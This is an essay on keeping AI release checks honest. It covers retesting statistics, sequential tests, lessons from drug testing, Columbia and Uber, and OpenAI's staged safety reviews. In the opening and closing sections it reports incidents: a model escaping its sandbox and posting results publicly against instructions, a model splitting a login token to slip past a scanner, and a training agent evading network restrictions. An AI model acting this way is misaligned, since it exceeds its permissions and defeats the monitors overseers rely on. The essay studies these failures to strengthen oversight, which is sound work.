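OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a staged release in which the company let some staff use a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted its results on a public site, although OpenAI had told it to post them only to Slack. In another case, a scanner blocked a login token, so the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces later. OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead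 of single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the old cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. It judged the remaining ones to be low-severity and restored limited access.

The replay is fairly weak evidence because OpenAI used only a small set of cases, the model doesn't always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, and the company had designed the safeguards around failures it already knew about. OpenAI also closed the public post quickly, but this didn't fully undo its effects, because other researchers had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

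### How retesting undoes the rule

Suppose a check passes an unsafe system 5% of the time. If the developer may try five times, needs only one pass, and the tries are independent, the system gets through with probability

$$1-0.95^5 = 22.6\%.$$

With 14 tries, it is more likely than not to pass at least once, even though nobody has altered the check and the report of the pass is truthful.

Retrying only after inconclusive results weakens the check less. In the earlier example of a thousand systems, an unsafe system passed 5% of the time, failed 50% of the time and otherwise got no verdict. If the developer reruns each inconclusive check until it gives a verdict, the unsafe system's pass rate rises to 9.1% (0.05/0.55), and a safe system's rises from 90% to 98.9%. Across the thousand systems, the reruns release about 87 more safe systems and 0.8 more unsafe ones, which may be a good trade.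 But the developer must then report the error rate for unsafe systems as 9.1% instead of 5%. The calculation also assumes that reruns are independent, which is wrong if the same cause keeps producing the inconclusive result.

Drug factories have the same temptation when a batch fails a laboratory test. The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) reports that inspectors found firms repeating a test until it passed and then disregarding the failures. It calls this "testing into compliance" and sets out how to retest properly:

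- The firm writes down the maximum number of retests beforehand and doesn't change it in response to the results.
- A second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, often does the retest.
- A retest replaces the original result only if the firm has clearly identified a laboratory error. Otherwise every result counts, and the firm may not average the failure away.
- If the results are still unsatisfactory when the retests run out, the firm rejects the batch or holds it for further investigation.

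The guidance still lets a firm release a batch after an inconclusive investigation. In its example, a drug must contain 90% to 110% of the stated dose. The first result is 89.5%, seven retests are all close to 99%, and a thorough investigation finds no error in the laboratory or the factory. The firm's quality unit might then reasonably release the batch. If the results were 89%, 90% and 91%, the average would be within the limits, but the retests would tend to confirm the problem.

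An AI developer should be careful with the first of these examples. The seven retests are reassuring because they come from one uniform sample, so the odd result was probably a measuring error. But a language model's answers vary, so one harmful answer in eight attempts may mean that the model gives a harmful answer about one time in eight. Similarly, the FDA rules out outlier tests when the goal is to measure variation in the product itself.

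### Tests that allow another look

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of tries and divide the permitted risk of error among them. A developer who wants five tries and at most a 5% risk overall can allow 1% for each. With a limit of one failure in 1,000 runs, each try then needs 4,603 clean runs instead of the 2,995 needed at 5%.

Drug trials that check their data partway through use a related method called alpha spending, where alpha is the permitted error rate. Each look includes the data from earlier looks, so the risks of error overlap, and each look can use slightly more than an equal share of alpha. Under a scheme that Stuart Pocock published in 1977, each of five looks gets about 1.6%. A 1979 scheme by Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming allows very little at the first looks, so only overwhelming results can end the trial early.

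Abraham Wald's sequential test, from 1945, lets testers check the results so far after every run. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes newer sequential tests as bets against the starting assumption. If the assumption is true, the bet is fair, so large winnings are evidence against the assumption. Wald's test can be explained the same way.

Suppose the starting assumption is that the system fails once in 1,000 runs, and the developer hopes that the true rate is one in 5,000. The tester starts with a stake of $1. After *n* runs with *k* failures, the stake is

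$$\left(\frac{1-0.0002}{1-0.001}\right)^{n-k}\left(\frac{0.0002}{0.001}\right)^{k}.$$

Each clean run raises the stake by 0.08%, and each failure cuts it by 80%. For a system exactly at the limit, these cancel out on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, and it is lower for a worse system. The tester can therefore pass the system as soon as the stake reaches $20, no matter how often anyone has checked the results. By the same reasoning, the tester can fail the system if the stake drops to five cents, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly failing a one-in-5,000 system.

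| Failures so far | Pass at run | Fail if the latest failure came by run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,743 | – |
| 1 | 5,755 | – |
| 2 | 7,766 | 280 |
| 3 | 9,778 | 2,292 |

A system that never fails needs 25% more runs than the fixed plan's 2,995, but a failure no longer ruins the test, because the tester can carry on. A system that fails once in 5,000 runs passes at least 95% of the time and needs roughly 6,000 runs on average, while a fixed plan that passes it about as often needs around 9,150. If a system fails about once in 2,000 runs, the stake tends neither to grow nor to shrink, so the test also needs a maximum length. If the test reaches that limit without a verdict, the block stays. If the developer retrains the system, the stake goes back to $1.

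Ordinary statistics don't allow this freedom. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value will eventually reject a true starting assumption. Their tests let an auditor choose each new case based on the last one, and can sometimes reach a conclusion after 20 observations. But passing such an audit shows robustness only if the auditor would have found a weakness if one existed.

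Wald's guarantee also depends on using his test as he designed it. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the test to decide when a language model has sampled enough answers to a question. The test worked well in practice, but its error guarantee didn't hold in that setting, so the paper proposes an always-valid rule instead.

### Other ways the rule decays

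A developer can follow the retesting rules perfectly and still make the check useless.

A developer can weaken the check by loosening the property it tests until the system satisfies it. Medical researchers do something similar when they change what a trial measures after it has started. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with the outcomes specified beforehand, and reported in 2019 that 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction. A property that changes after the first inconclusive result is a warning sign, but a narrower property is legitimate if the developer narrows the permitted use to match.

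Another is to drop the hard cases. In 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a risk to test for under its main safety policy. Fortune (2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the downgrade a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher told the magazine that it seemed reasonable to rely on the terms of service, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework similarly suggests that monitoring after release may suit manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but monitoring after release can't block the release. A developer who drops a test for this reason should list the risk as "not assessed", so that running fewer tests doesn't make its safety record look better.

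Relabelling is harder to spot because it can happen between one meeting and the next. In January 2003, foam from the space shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank struck its wing during launch. Engineers ran a damage model that predicted deep damage to the heat-resistant tiles. The result was inconclusive because the model tended to overestimate damage, as the engineers knew, and the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces used to calibrate it. Managers treated the result as showing no threat to the flight, and *Columbia* broke up on re-entry, killing all seven people on board. A good way to catch relabelling is to compare the testers' wording with the summary executives receive.

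*Columbia* also shows how waivers become routine. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam may have come off on every mission, and from the same part of the tank on 10% of the flights with visible evidence. TIME reported that the shuttle had accumulated what one board member called "a pretty deep stack" of safety waivers, though he accepted that many were legitimate. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Self evaluation tool* warns that getting away with breaking a limit encourages people to break it again.

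Those successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. NASA had flown 87 missions without losing a shuttle since *Challenger*, but by the rule of three, that record was compatible with a loss rate as high as one flight in 29. Small risks also add up. If 100 open waivers each carry an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5%. Whoever signs the next waiver should see that total. A waiver that people keep renewing is a sign that they no longer enforce the limit.

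Finally, people switch off a check that blocks too much. In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then suppressed its braking for a full second. Uber had deliberately added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It had also disengaged the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

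By the time Uber's car recognized the danger, braking within the system's limits couldn't have prevented the collision, so the late recognition mattered more than the delay before braking. But Uber's fallback during that delay was the human operator, who had spent most of the last six seconds looking down and whom the car didn't alert when the delay began. If a check causes too many false alarms, the developer should make it more accurate or have it trigger a milder response. A sudden drop in blocks with no improvement in the check suggests that somebody has muted it.

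### A model policy

A short policy for releases could guard against most of this. The time limits are only illustrative.

1. **Criteria.** Before the first run, the testers write down the property, the limit, the confidence level, the stopping rule and the number of retests. If the result meets neither the criterion for a pass nor the one for a fail, every report calls it "inconclusive".
2. **Deadline.** Within five working days, the testers state the probable cause and choose a response. If the question is still open after 60 days, the block stays and the developer must either fund more work or abandon the release.
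3. **Who decides.** A safety lead whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch makes the decision. The team that built the system can argue its case but has no vote.
4. **Who may overrule.** Only a safety committee of the board can overrule a block. It must do so in writing, for at most 90 days, and can renew the waiver once. The safety lead can reimpose the block if new evidence appears.
5. **What the company publishes.** At release, it publishes every result, including those it later replaced, along with any waivers and the reasons for them. If it has changed a criterion, it gives the verdict under both versions. If the doubt concerns a system already in use, it tells the regulator within three working days, the deadline American drug companies have for reporting a possible failure in a batch they have already distributed.

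The deadline puts pressure on the developer without turning silence into approval, as the 60-day limit in the 1938 drug law did.

The company should also track a few figures, and treat improvements with some suspicion.

| Figure | A fall may mean | Or it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of checks that are inconclusive | Better tests | Relabelling, or dropped cases |
| Share of blocked systems later found unsafe | Safer systems | Nobody investigated them properly |
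| Time to clear a block | Faster testing | Reviewers approving without looking |
| Waivers granted and renewed | Fewer unresolved risks | People bypassing the check without asking |

Running the check on a few systems already known to be unsafe helps tell these explanations apart. If more of them pass than before, the check has become weaker.

The share of blocked systems later found unsafe is particularly useful because it estimates the probability *p* in the expected-cost rule. In the example of a thousand systems, 9 of about 97 inconclusive ones were unsafe. Investigating all of them would give a 95% confidence interval for *p* of roughly 5% to 17%. Blocking would therefore break even when a bad release did somewhere between about 5 and 19 times as much harm as a good one did good. The developer should also report how many blocked systems were never resolved, because leaving out the hardest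 cases could make the share look too low.

### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

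The stages call for different evidence. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm. Staff use gives the model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI first tests how well aligned the model is and how easy it is to monitor. Some of these tests replay records of earlier coding work. Public release brings more users, some of them hostile, so it calls for further tests, including external tests for the most capable models. OpenAI also reviews the warnings its monitors raised during staff use.

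Like the model policy, this requires evidence before each step, but OpenAI's criteria for clearing a block are much less definite. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that AI companies' policies set numerical thresholds for the abilities that should trigger action, but not for the safeguards needed to resume. Without such a standard, a company under pressure to restart can decide that whatever safeguards it has just built are enough. OpenAI's governance framework does require the kind of written justification that the EU Code calls for, which gives reviewers a reason to reopen the decision if conditions change.

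OpenAI also gives the power to overrule to people closer to the launch than the model policy does. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had often requested more data before a final review.

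Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. OpenAI has already published an awkward incident, in which an agent in training got round the company's network restrictions on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for another two and a half hours. If the August rule for critical alerts applied, that was well past its 30-minute limit. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers of blocking.

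It has also built a central system, Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Output from frontier research models also stops if Control Room is unavailable, so this part of the process fails closed.

OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders examine its checks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will work inside the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Transluce's staff will work on site and report to both OpenAI and the public, which could expose a weak test before OpenAI relies on it to clear a block.
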